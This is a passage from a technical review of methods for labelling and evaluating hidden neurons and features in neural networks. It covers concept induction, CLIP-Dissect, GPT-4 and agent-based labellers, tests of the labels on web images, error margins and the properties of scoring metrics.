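| With subtraction (γ = 1) | **34.4** | **39.1** | **41.2** |

Most of the improvement came from better candidate words. Contrast helped at both stages, but by only two or three points each.

The strength of the subtraction mattered in a test on images of skin lesions because the positive and negative images were so alike (an average similarity of 0.96). Full subtraction removed much of the useful information and did worse than CLIP-Dissect when the eight diagnoses were the only possible labels. The milder version achieved the highest correlation of all after the researchers added labels that GPT-5.2 had produced from both sets of images.

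### Agents that test their own descriptions

A dataset of images may not contain the close negative a researcher needs, but when the model being explained is a language model, a program can write one. Several recent systems do this with agents, which are language models that use tools and choose each step based on earlier results. Most of these systems describe sparse autoencoder features rather than individual neurons.

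*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for every role in such a system. It starts with the ten passages that activate a feature most and forms several competing explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence that should activate the feature, runs the sentence through the network and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different test, and repeats this until it has accepted or rejected every explanation or reached a limit.

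One feature had the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a website that collects automatic explanations. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, so it narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but not to a sentence about a lock on a door.

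Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on four layers in each of three language models. In one test, a model wrote new sentences from each description, and the score was the share of those sentences that activated the feature above half its highest known activation. SAGE scored higher than Neuronpedia in all twelve layers, with 0.97 versus 0.75 in one layer and 0.67 versus 0.12 in another. In the other test, a model used the description to predict activations on existing text. The correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE and from 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia.

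The first test measures whether an explanation can be used to write activating sentences. This favours SAGE, which keeps explanations by the same criterion. An explanation could pass this test while covering only one of a feature's triggers. SAGE's gains were smaller on the second test, which also penalises missing triggers. Han and colleagues examined only ten features per layer, so a single feature can shift an average noticeably. One round of testing used about 26,500 tokens.

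*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system, InterpAgent. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, including the difference in activation between the two groups, and revises them up to four times. If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

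A revised explanation ranked first for 79 percent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64 percent with GPT-4o mini. These percentages do not show that revision improves a typical explanation, because the original is ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time, which is close to the results for Gemini and Claude and well above the result for GPT-4o mini.

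It clearly helped in some cases. For one feature, the original explanation was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the revised one identified informal French, which the original had missed. With GPT-4o mini, the whole procedure took 13 calls to the model and about three minutes per feature, and cost $0.0061. A single explanation without tests took seven seconds and cost $0.0002. Running the whole procedure on 1,000 features would cost about $6 with GPT-4o mini, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate about $124 with the larger GPT-5.4.

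They also tried InterpAgent on ordinary neurons in a small network trained on Python code. Other researchers had already identified four important neurons by hand, and InterpAgent found two of them. In tests of 14 neurons, its explanations predicted with 75 percent average accuracy whether a prompt would activate the neuron, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This network had been trained with most of its connections removed, which tends to make neurons easier to explain, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

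Letting an agent design its own experiments does not always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that explains larger components of language models, mainly attention heads, which move information between words. The agent designed its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations matched published ones about as well as those the same model gave when it received a fixed set of results and answered once.

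Haklay and colleagues also question this way of scoring agents. Claude appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks. The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One head was known as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. In 150 new examples, that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

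### Transparent search or fluent description

Dalal and colleagues object that using GPT-4 and CLIP means explaining one opaque network with another. If GPT-4 returns "public transport" for a beauty salon, a researcher can only guess why. If a logic-based learner had returned it, the researcher could look up which objects fall under that class, find the misplaced tram and correct the annotation. The learner would then return a different answer, and the researcher would know why it had changed.

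A chosen vocabulary also lets experts decide which distinctions matter. Dalal and colleagues give the example of medical terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which a list of common English words would probably lack. An exhaustive search, such as the one by La Rosa and Gilpin, can also establish that no formula of a given length fits a neuron well, whereas a good description may still exist when a language model fails to find one.

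People can inspect the steps from annotations to label, but the label can still mislead, as "SelfConnectedObject" did in the warehouse trials. A logic-based learner also cannot name anything the annotations leave out.

The best argument for using language models is that a label is only a hypothesis, so whether it survives testing matters more than where it came from. Readers can see that "can't" activates the feature and "won't" does not without knowing why GPT-5 proposed "can't". InterpAgent records every explanation, prompt and activation, so people can inspect the tests even though they can't inspect the model that wrote them. Language models can also suggest ideas that are not in a preset vocabulary, and they cost little to run.

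This argument is weaker when another model does the testing. Bouanani and colleagues used one image-text model to find similar images and another to rate the labels. If both associate spiders with webs too strongly, the second may give a high rating to a label that results from the first one's mistake. Measuring activations avoids part of this problem, but a model still chooses the test sentences and may not include one that would refute its explanation.

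The two approaches can be combined. A language model could suggest concepts missing from the annotations, annotators or a segmentation model could mark them, and a logical search could then find the best combination. Dalal and colleagues present concept induction as an addition to other methods, for cases where provable correctness matters more than the cost of annotation. How it compares with current models is unknown, because their comparison used GPT-4 and none of the four studies from 2025 and 2026 described here included a logic-based learner.

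## Testing neuron labels on new images

A concept learner picks a label because it fits the probing images, so a good fit on those images is weak evidence that the label is right. A better test uses images that were not used to choose the label. Dalal and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 on labels from ECII, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4, and extended the analysis in 2026.

### The network and the new images

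The network was a ResNet50V2, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. Dalal and colleagues trained it further on ten kinds of scene from ADE20K: bathrooms, bedrooms, building facades, conference rooms, dining rooms, highways, kitchens, living rooms, skyscrapers and streets. They picked categories with many images and included some that share objects. Training and validation together used 6,187 images. The network classified 86.5 percent of the validation images correctly, while the five other networks they tried reached at most 53.6 percent.

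They then ran 1,370 other ADE20K images through the network and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its last dense layer before the output. Fourteen neurons stayed at zero for every image. For each of the other 50, ECII compared positive and negative examples chosen with the 80 and 20 percent cut-offs described earlier. Its description with the highest coverage became the neuron's label.

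To test a label, Dalal and colleagues entered it into Google Images and downloaded the first results, in most cases up to 200. They chose Google Images because they wanted the system to be easy for anyone to use. For a label with two concepts, such as "mountain, bushes", the results had to match both. The results for a neuron's own label are its target images, and the results for all the other labels are its non-target images. The target activation rate is the share of target images that activate the neuron, and the non-target activation rate is the same share for non-target images.

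The test had two stages.

1. **Confirmation.** This stage used 80 percent of the images. A label counts as confirmed if its target activation rate is at least 80 percent, whatever the non-target rate. Dalal and colleagues call this cut-off "somewhat arbitrary".
2. **Statistical test.** This stage used the remaining 20 percent, and only for confirmed labels. It asks whether target images produce higher activations than non-target images.

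### Neuron 1 and the crosswalk

ECII labelled neuron 1 "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The search for this label produced 233 images, of which 186 went into the first stage. The neuron was active for 165 of those 186, a target rate of 88.7 percent, which confirmed the label. The non-target rate was 28.9 percent.

Dalal and colleagues also looked at the exceptions. Most of the crosswalk images that did not activate the neuron were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K. One showed mostly sky and a sign, but not the crossing. The non-target images that did activate the neuron came from searches such as "central_reservation" (the strip between the two directions of a road), "road, car" and "fire_hydrant", and often showed other parts of a road.

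Several of these non-target images also contained bushes or other plants. ECII's third-best description of the neuron was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993. Only 48.1 percent of the images from a search for that description activated the neuron. The two descriptions differed by only 0.001 in coverage, but testing them on new images showed a difference of 40 percentage points in target rate.

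The result does not show that the neuron detects crosswalks in particular, because GPT-4's label for the same neuron, "Street Scene", did about equally well, with a target rate of 92.1 percent and a non-target rate of 29.9 percent. Separating the two labels would require images of streets without crosswalks and images of crosswalks with little of the street in view.

### The Mann-Whitney U test

The second stage compares the size of the activations. Because many activations are exactly zero, they are not normally distributed, so Dalal and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which depends only on the values' ranks.

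Suppose three target images have activations of 5, 3 and 2, and four non-target images have activations of 4, 1, 0 and 0. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a target image with a non-target image. The 5 is higher than all four non-target values, and the 3 and the 2 are each higher than three of them, so the target image has the higher activation in 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 pairs. This count is called U. (A tied pair adds one half.) If the label made no difference, we would expect about six. With m target and n non-target images, the usual approximation for larger samples turns U into a z-score:

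z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

Here z = (10 − 6)/√8, or about 1.4. The usual two-sided threshold for significance is 1.96, so seven images are too few to rule out chance, even though the target image has the higher value in ten of twelve pairs. The sign of z depends on which group comes first. The published scores are negative for ECII and GPT-4 and positive for CLIP-Dissect, but both signs mean that target images had higher activations.

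Neuron 1 activated for 43 of the 47 remaining crosswalk images (91.5 percent), compared with 28.9 percent of the non-target images. Its median activation was 4.13 for the crosswalk images and 0 for the non-target images. The z-score was −8.92, which would be extremely unlikely if activations did not differ between the two groups.

A statistically significant difference can be small. Neuron 18, labelled "slope", passed with a z-score of −2.03 and a p-value of 0.02. Using the formula and the number of images, we can calculate that a slope image had the higher activation in only about 60 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For neuron 1, the figure is above 80 percent.

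### Three methods compared

The table counts neurons in the first two rows and different labels in the last two, because several neurons can share a label.

| | ECII | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | **27** |
| Neurons that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | **26** |
| Different confirmed labels | **19** | 5 | 14 |
| Different labels that also passed the statistical test | **18** | 5 | 14 |

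"Building", for neuron 0, was the only confirmed ECII label to fail the statistical test. In the second stage, 81.0 percent of the building images activated that neuron, but so did 73.4 percent of the other images. Dalal and colleagues did not adjust for running 20 tests. The strictest common adjustment divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, which would also exclude the labels for neurons 18 and 49, leaving 17 labels.

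The table corrects two published figures for GPT-4. The article reports that neuron 31 failed with a p-value of 0.164, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016, so the decimal point is probably misplaced and 26 neurons passed, not 25. The article also reports that 12 different GPT-4 labels passed, apparently by subtracting the two reported failures from 14. But those two labels, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", both passed for other neurons, so the correct number is 14.

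Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, which is true if we count each distinct label once, but GPT-4 gave more neurons a confirmed label. Repeated labels are not necessarily a fault, because a network that has learned to recognise kitchens may well have several neurons that respond to them. Many of GPT-4's labels were names of rooms that the network had been trained to recognise, while most of concept induction's named objects. The two methods often described the same neuron at different levels, and the test gives no reason to prefer the object or the room. Sixteen neurons had a confirmed label from both, including neuron 8 ("shower_stall, cistern" and "Bathroom") and neuron 30 ("teapot, saucepan" and "Kitchen").

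CLIP-Dissect did surprisingly poorly. For 31 of the 48 neurons listed for it, images found with the label activated the neuron less often than images found with other labels, which is no better than we would expect from random words. For example, it labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", but only 8.9 percent of bedroom images activated that neuron, compared with 100 percent of road images. In its developers' evaluation, about two thirds of labels were a good match. Either the method works badly on this network or it was applied incorrectly, so the count of eight confirmed neurons may understate what it can do.

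### Labels that failed

Thirty of ECII's 50 labels were not confirmed, and coverage gave no warning of this.

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Target rate | Non-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 25 | spatula, nuts | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 58 | plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent_tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% |

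None of the 87 images for "paper_towels, jar" activated neuron 60, although the label had classified 99.9 percent of the probing images correctly. The label for neuron 28 had a perfect score and also failed, while "footboard, chain" was confirmed with a coverage of 0.982, the lowest of any confirmed label. Coverage can be close to 1 simply because negatives far outnumber positives.

For 11 of the 30 neurons, ECII's label did worse than the other labels on average. Neuron 6 is one of them, but GPT-4 labelled it "Kitchen", and 86.6 percent of kitchen images activated it. ECII seems to have found objects that happened to appear in a few strongly activating kitchens.

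GPT-4 also labeled neuron 60 "Kitchen", but this label had a target rate of only 0.6 percent. Hardly any web image activates this neuron, so almost any label would fail. It may respond to something rare, or to a feature of ADE20K photographs that search results lack.

### What counts as an activation

The 2026 article gives two thresholds for these rates. Its captions for the label results define the target rate as the share of images that activate a neuron above 80 percent of its maximum. A later table lists many of the same numbers under the heading ">0", as does *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024). The figures for neuron 0 are 89.024 and 72.328 percent under both descriptions, so only one description can be right.

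The published rates must count every activation above zero, because the reported activations are too low for the rates to be based on the 80 percent threshold. Dalal and colleagues reported that threshold as 8.72 for neuron 1. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk images in the second stage had reached it, the average over all 47 would be at least 43 × 8.72/47, or about 8.0, but the reported average is 4.17. For neuron 43, the non-target rate is 85.0 percent, yet only 2.9 percent of non-target images exceed even 60 percent of the neuron's maximum.

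This makes confirmation a weaker result than the captions suggest. ECII chose each label to describe strong activations, but the test also counts very weak ones. At least half of the 47 crosswalk images had an activation of 4.13 or less, too low to qualify as positive examples when ECII chose the label. We can conclude that crosswalk images usually activate neuron 1 to some degree, but not that they usually activate it strongly.

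### Labels that pass too easily

Confirmation also does not depend on the non-target rate. Neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation", was confirmed with a target rate of 95.5 percent and a non-target rate of 85.0 percent. Because images from the other searches activate it more than 80 percent of the time on average, an unrelated label would also have a good chance of confirmation. The statistical test adds some evidence for the label, because activations were clearly higher for central reservations, with a median of 8.08 compared with 3.60.

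Labels with almost nothing in common can pass both stages for the same neuron. ECII labelled neuron 18 "slope", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dining" and GPT-4 labelled it "Outdoor Scenery". All three labels had target rates between 92 and 94 percent and passed the statistical test. Their non-target rates were also high, between 69 and 75 percent, so the neuron is active for most images of any kind.

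If confirmation also required a non-target rate below 50 percent, 7 of ECII's 20 neurons would remain, along with 3 of CLIP-Dissect's 8 and 15 of GPT-4's 27. The comparison is rough because each method's non-target images came from searches for its own labels. Dalal and colleagues later used non-target rates to attach an error margin to each label.

A high non-target rate can also exaggerate the problem. The non-target images for neuron 48, labelled "road", include the results for "cross_walk", "central_reservation" and "road, car". Most of these presumably show a road, so a perfect road detector would have a high non-target rate too. A fairer test would use close negatives and leave out images that happen to contain the concept.

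### The effect of using web images

Testing a label on new images from the web, rather than on more images from ADE20K, can show whether the label depends on an accidental pattern in that collection, such as a certain style of photograph. A label that depends on such a pattern will probably fail on the web images, so a label that passes is more likely to hold outside ADE20K.

A failure is harder to interpret because the label may be wrong, the images may differ too much in style from those the network learned from, or the search may have returned images of something else. Dalal and colleagues counted every search result as an example of its label, which could have affected the results for neuron 62. ECII's best label for this neuron was "sideboard", with a target rate of 21.0 percent, but "buffet", another of its three best descriptions, reached 83.6 percent. The two words can refer to the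 same piece of furniture. However, a search for "buffet" probably also returns tables covered with food, and GPT-4's label for the neuron, "Dining Room", reached 95.0 percent. The neuron may respond to dining rooms or laid tables, so "buffet" may have passed for a reason unrelated to the furniture in the annotations.

The source of the images also changes the non-target rate. For neuron 43, it was 85.0 percent on web images and 44.9 percent on ADE20K images. Each figure describes the neuron's behaviour on one mixture of images, so neither is the true rate.

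The second stage does not solve these problems, because its images come from the same searches as the first stage's. It can show that a result was not a fluke of the particular images, but any peculiarity of the search results will affect both stages.

### Reading concepts from the whole layer

Dalal and colleagues also asked whether a concept can be recognised from all 64 activations together. For each concept from the three methods, confirmed or not, they collected web images with and without the concept and ran them through the network. They trained a classifier on the activations from 80 percent of the images and tested it on the rest.

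They used two kinds of support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The linear version gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. The non-linear version can draw a curved boundary between the two groups.

| Method | Concepts | Mean accuracy, linear | Mean accuracy, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECII | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | **0.916** | **0.926** |
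| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

ECII has more concepts than neurons because its two-part labels were split. The differences between methods are small. ECII and CLIP-Dissect did not differ significantly with either classifier. ECII did better than GPT-4 with the linear classifier (p = 0.03), and CLIP-Dissect did better than GPT-4 with the non-linear one (p = 0.049). With six comparisons, two p-values this close to the significance threshold are not strong evidence.

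Dalal and colleagues argue that ECII's longer list of concepts lowers its average, and they report that its 22 most accurate concepts average 0.96. But picking the best third of any list raises the average, and they did not make the same selection for the other methods.

These accuracies are not evidence that the labels of individual neurons are correct. The classifier for "paper towels" was right 91.7 percent of the time, although no image found with neuron 60's label, "paper_towels, jar", activated that neuron. The linear classifier for "spatula" reached 92.0 percent accuracy, although the label "spatula, nuts" had a target rate of only 2.4 percent for neuron 25.

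A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two neurons, A and B, have the following activations on six images.

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With paper towels | 1, 5, 9 | 0, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Without paper towels | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 10 | −1, −1, −1 |

Neuron A has the same three activations in both groups, so it gives no information about paper towels by itself. The best threshold on neuron B classifies four of the six images correctly. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B classifies all six correctly, because the layer's information about paper towels is in the difference between the two activations. With 64 neurons, a classifier can find many more such combinations, even if the label fits no single neuron.

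A concept can also be readable because it occurs together with something else that the layer represents. CLIP-Dissect's list included "Dallas" and "Mississauga", and the linear classifiers for these two cities had accuracies of 95.5 and 93.2 percent. A network trained to sort scenes into ten categories did not need to learn what distinguishes Dallas from other cities. Photographs of Dallas probably show skylines and highways, which the layer represents well, and the classifier only had to distinguish them from its negative images. With photographs of Houston as negatives, the accuracy would probably have been much lower. The classifiers therefore have the same ambiguity as neuron labels, and their accuracy depends just as much on the choice of negatives.

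### A second dataset

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025), members of the same research group repeated the experiment on SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes. They used the same ten categories as before, except that snowy mountains replaced conference rooms. This time the most accurate network was InceptionV3, which classified 92.7 percent of the validation images correctly. Its last dense layer before the output again had 64 neurons. The researchers collected up to 100 web images per label and kept the same 80/20 split and confirmation rule.

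ECII's labels were confirmed for 32 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the Mann-Whitney test. The three labels that failed were "cars" for neuron 28, "plant" for neuron 40 and "field" for neuron 50. One neuron again received the label "crosswalk". Its rates were 81.3 percent for target images and 23.4 percent for non-target images, much like those of neuron 1 in the first network.

Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier study, but that study had 20 neurons with 19 different labels. Six of the 32 SUN2012 neurons share the label "snowy_mountain", which is also one of the network's ten output categories, and three other labels occur twice. The SUN2012 network therefore has 24 different confirmed labels, compared with 19 for ADE20K. It did somewhat better by either count, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

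The second stage used only about 20 images per label, and the results were less stable. Five of the 32 neurons had target rates below 80 percent in this stage and would not have been confirmed on those images alone. The target rate for "bedroom, duvet" fell from 85 to 65 percent. Many non-target rates were also high, such as 77.9 percent for "fence" and 75.0 percent for "field".

The replication shows that the ADE20K result does not depend on one network or one set of annotations. It tests the method as a whole less independently, because the categories, the learner, the class hierarchy and the image collection method were nearly the same. Both networks classify photographs of scenes, and both studies examined only the last dense layer before the output.

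## Measuring how far a label can be trusted

Someone who reads the label "crosswalk" beside neuron 1 will want to know what share of the images that activate the neuron show a crosswalk. The target rates from the ADE20K experiment instead measure the share of crosswalk images that activate the neuron. These two shares can be very different when a concept is rare.

### Five scores from one table

Suppose a neuron labeled "boat" is active for 10 of 1,000 images, and 12 of the 1,000 images show a boat. The neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds some threshold.

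| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 8 | 2 |
| Neuron inactive | 4 | 986 |

Five common scores come from these four numbers.

- **Precision** is the share of activating images that show the concept, 8/10 = 0.8.
- **Recall** is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, 8/12 = 0.67. It is the same as the target activation rate.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron, 2/988 = 0.002. It is the same as the non-target activation rate.
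- **Coverage** is the share of all images on which label and neuron agree, (8 + 986)/1,000 = 0.994.
- **IoU** is the number of images with both the concept and an activation, divided by the number with at least one of them, 8/14 = 0.57.

With 990 negatives, as in the earlier example, a label that is true of none of the images, such as "unicorn", still has a coverage of 0.99. This is only 0.004 less than "boat", even though its precision and IoU are both 0. Statisticians call such a surplus of negatives class imbalance.

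### Error margins and Bayes' rule

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues proposed error margins to show users how reliable a labelled neuron is. An error margin is the neuron's non-target activation rate, the percentage of images without the labelled concept that activate it above a given threshold. They calculated it at thresholds of 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", the error margins on web images were 32.7, 12.4, 3.7 and 0.8 percent.

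12.4 percent of the images without a buffet activate neuron 62 above 20 percent of its maximum. Dalal and colleagues conclude that when a new image activates the neuron this strongly, the network has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4 percent of cases. This confuses the false-positive rate, which is a share of the images without a buffet, with the share of activating images that have no buffet.

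Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p be the share of all images that show a buffet, r the target rate and f the non-target rate. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

The published target rate for "buffet", 83.6 percent, counts every activation above zero, so the rate above the 20 percent threshold can be no higher. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet. At most 17 of these activate the neuron above the threshold, and so do about 121 of the other 980. An activation therefore indicates a buffet in at most 17 of 138 cases, or about 12 percent, which makes the error rate at least 88 percent rather than at most 12 percent.

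The interpretation by Dalal and colleagues would be correct only if at least 51 percent of the images showed a buffet. The next table gives the highest possible precision for three values of p, using both the non-target rate from the web images and the higher rate they later measured on ADE20K.

| Share of images with a buffet | Non-target rate 12.4% (web) | Non-target rate 25.8% (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|
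| 2% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 87% | 76% |

A stricter threshold lowers the non-target rate but also excludes some buffets. Only 0.8 percent of the images without a buffet exceed 60 percent of the maximum activation. With p at 2 percent, precision at that threshold would be 67 percent if 83.6 percent of the buffets also exceeded it, but 20 percent if only 10 percent did. The published tables give target rates only for activations above zero, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer to the true precision.

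### The check on ADE20K

Dalal and colleagues used ADE20K to test whether the margins hold for other images. Its annotations were too incomplete for this, so they paid Mechanical Turk workers to add missing concepts to 1,050 randomly chosen images, from a list of the concepts under test. Dalal and colleagues then measured the non-target rates again and checked whether these were no higher than on the web images.

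For "buffet", the rate above the 20 percent threshold was 25.8 percent, about twice the margin of 12.4 percent. The label's rates were also higher on ADE20K at the other three thresholds.

Testing 33 concepts at four thresholds gave 132 margins. Dalal and colleagues counted a margin as confirmed if a Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.05, and 72 margins passed. But for 21 of those 72, the published rates are higher on ADE20K than on the web, so the margin did not hold. The last column of the table shows the simpler comparison of rates for all 132.

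| Threshold | Confirmed margins | Confirmed, but higher on ADE20K | All margins higher on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 13 of 33 | 0 | 5 of 33 |
| Above 20% | 15 of 33 | 2 | 5 of 33 |
| Above 40% | 21 of 33 | 8 | 15 of 33 |
| Above 60% | 23 of 33 | 11 | 18 of 33 |
| Total | 72 of 132 | 21 | 43 of 132 |

As the threshold rises, more margins are confirmed but fewer actually held. The Mann-Whitney test works on ranks, so it can give a very small p-value even where the share of images above a threshold went up. Some of these increases are small enough to be chance, such as the one from 1.27 to 1.38 percent for "closet and air conditioning". But for "crosswalk", which counts as confirmed, the share above the 40 percent threshold rose from 1.5 to 9.8 percent.

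A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compared the two sets of rates at each threshold, but only for the confirmed margins. The summary table lists a p-value below 0.05 at every threshold, but the full table lists 0.058 at the highest threshold.

By the plain comparison, 89 of the 132 margins held, including 56 of the 66 at the two lower thresholds. These results are useful information about false-positive rates, but they don't measure how often an activation is a correct detection. Dalal and colleagues could calculate that figure, the precision on the re-annotated images, from the data they collected.

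### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Precision alone would not be enough either. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that responds to pets. Of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" has a precision of 1, but so does "animal", because every activating picture shows an animal. "Pet" also has a recall of 1, but so do "dog" and "cat", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only IoU singles out the right label. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

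(They use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. Dalal and colleagues treat the activation as a detector of the concept, and the names here follow that usage.)

Oikarinen and colleagues show that very different-looking evaluations from 19 studies have the same basic form. Each one compares a neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels for whether those inputs have the concept. The evaluations differ in the score, the source of the concept labels, whether they treat whole inputs or smaller parts, and the probing dataset. This shared form lets researchers test the scores separately from everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two such tests, both of which start with the correct concept labels for a neuron.

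- The **missing-labels test** removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it. The altered label is too narrow, like "dog" for the pet neuron, so its score should fall.
- The **extra-labels test** adds the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it. The altered label is too broad, like "animal", and again its score should fall.

All scores are scaled from 0 to 1, and a fall counts if it is larger than 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, with real neurons from vision and language models and with simulated ones.

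The table illustrates the differences with an invented neuron that is active for exactly the 10 images in 1,000 that show its concept. The missing-labels test keeps the label on 5 of these images, and the extra-labels test increases the number of labeled images to 20. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random image with the concept has a higher activation than a random image without it, with ties counted as one half. The last column gives the published results.

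| Score | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | fails extra labels |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | fails missing labels |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | fails both |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 | fails missing labels |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | passes |

Coverage and AUC change slightly in this example. But if the neuron were active for only one image in 10,000, removing half the labels would lower coverage by 0.00005, too little to notice. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures come from this kind of class imbalance. For neurons active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every score except precision passed the extra-labels test.

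Cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and F1 (an average of precision and recall) also passed both tests. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

Several popular evaluations do badly. Many studies show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. That measures only precision, so "animal" would score as well as "pet". A common shortcut for language models is to calculate the correlation on a sample that is half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. Correlation normally passes both tests, but it fails the extra-labels test on this sample because strongly activating inputs dominate.

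The test of the ADE20K labels has the opposite weakness. Its confirmation stage measures recall, and its second stage uses the Mann-Whitney U, which is AUC multiplied by the number of pairs. Both metrics fail the missing-labels test, so a neuron that responds to roads in general could pass both stages with the narrower label "crosswalk".

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose function is known, mainly output neurons. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81, recall 0.80, coverage 0.72 and precision 0.67. Recall did almost as well as IoU, so a score that fails a test can still be useful when all the wrong labels name quite different things. Scores that use the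 size of each activation had an advantage over those that use only whether it exceeds a threshold. One weakness of cosine similarity is that adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change it greatly.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Hidden neurons may also differ systematically from output neurons, and none of these scores measures a neuron's effect on the network's output.

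### The cost of checking rare concepts

Studies have relied on precision partly because it is cheap to measure. People only need to judge the activating images, whereas correlation and IoU require a judgement about every image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that judging every image would cost about $600 for one label of one neuron, with three raters per image.

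Raters also make mistakes. In a small trial with easily recognised concepts such as "lizard", Mechanical Turk workers were wrong 13 percent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images showed a lizard, a worker with this error rate would mark about 9 of the 10, but also about 129 of the other 990. As with the buffets, most of the marked images would not contain the concept. The workers who re-annotated ADE20K may have made similar errors.

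A majority vote does not solve the problem. If two of three raters report a lizard and their errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that there is one is only 6 percent. If all three report one, the chance is 75 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use these probabilities instead of the votes, which cuts the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth.

They save more by mostly showing raters images that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, scores as likely to show the concept. They then weight each image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. The shortcut with half strong and half random inputs lacks this correction. Together, the two measures lowered the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The labels with the highest correlations came from a method called Linear Explanations,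 which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

### Evaluation with generated images

An earlier approach, *CoSy*, needs no raters. It works in three steps.

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model (Stable Diffusion XL in most of the experiments) and generate a set of pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's activations.
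3. Compare the two sets of activations, using AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD). MAD is the average activation for the generated pictures minus the average for the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs.

This method works for any label a person can write, even one with no annotated photographs, but it depends on generated pictures having the same effect as real ones. For 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers, the activations for generated and real pictures of the same category overlapped strongly, though those for generated pictures were slightly higher. The scores also separated right labels from wrong ones. In ResNet-18, the true category names had an average AUC of 0.98 and MAD of 6.46, while random names had 0.47 and −0.11.

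A label that is slightly too narrow is much harder to reject than a random name. Suppose a neuron responds to all cats but is labelled "black cat". The generated images of black cats activate it strongly, and few of the control photographs show cats of any colour, so the label scores nearly as high as "cat". This is why AUC and MAD both fail the missing-labels test.

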